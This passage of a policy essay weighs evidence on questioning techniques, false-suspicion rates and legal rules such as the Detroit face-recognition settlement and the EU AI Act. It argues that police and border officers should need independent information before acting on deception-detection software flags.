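Requiring independent information gives reviewers more to judge from, without trying to change how they think. The best evidence that this helps comes from *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006), in which 82 police trainees each questioned a suspect in a mock crime. All the trainees had evidence about the suspect. Half had been trained to hold it back, ask open questions about the suspect's movements and then compare the answers with the evidence. Innocent suspects tend to mention the facts freely, while guilty ones tend to avoid or deny them and so contradict evidence they don't know the police have. The trained group judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group.

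If reviewers in the street example matched the trained group's accuracy on both offenders and innocent people, they would cut the number of innocent people for each offender from 625 to about 107. But both groups of trainees had evidence about a particular crime, which the untrained group used poorly. A deception flag gives reviewers no such evidence, and a stranger on a concourse usually has no connection to any known crime.

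In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) tested a method for screening people about whom nothing is known. In a randomised trial at international airports, security agents either looked for suspicious behaviour or tested passengers' accounts of themselves in conversation. For example, an agent might ask someone who claimed to work in a certain city about things a person working there would know. The agents who tested accounts detected 66% of the passengers who were lying as part of the trial, while those who relied on behavioural signs detected less than 5%.

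This is strong evidence for questioning people instead of reading their demeanour, because the trial took place at real checkpoints where liars were rare. The trial did not test how agents question someone whom software has already flagged, and knowing about the flag might lead them to ask accusing questions. The method would still produce many false suspicions. For example, if one passenger in 1,000 were lying and agents wrongly suspected 3% of honest passengers, they would suspect about 45 honest people for every liar they caught.

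Some police rules already require independent information before an arrest. Under the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. The rule addresses the mistake in his case, but it has not been tested in a controlled study. According to Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate in Britain found that some officers had treated scores from searches of stored images as entirely accurate and failed to make further inquiries.

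The AI Act comes closest to requiring independent information about a flagged person in its ban on predicting crime, which exempts software that supports an assessment already based on verifiable facts. The Act sets no similar condition for lie detectors used by police and border officers. A rule that officers must find such information before detaining or accusing someone would protect innocent people even if the officers believed the software. But it could not prevent the first stop, because officers often have to stop a stranger to get any information.
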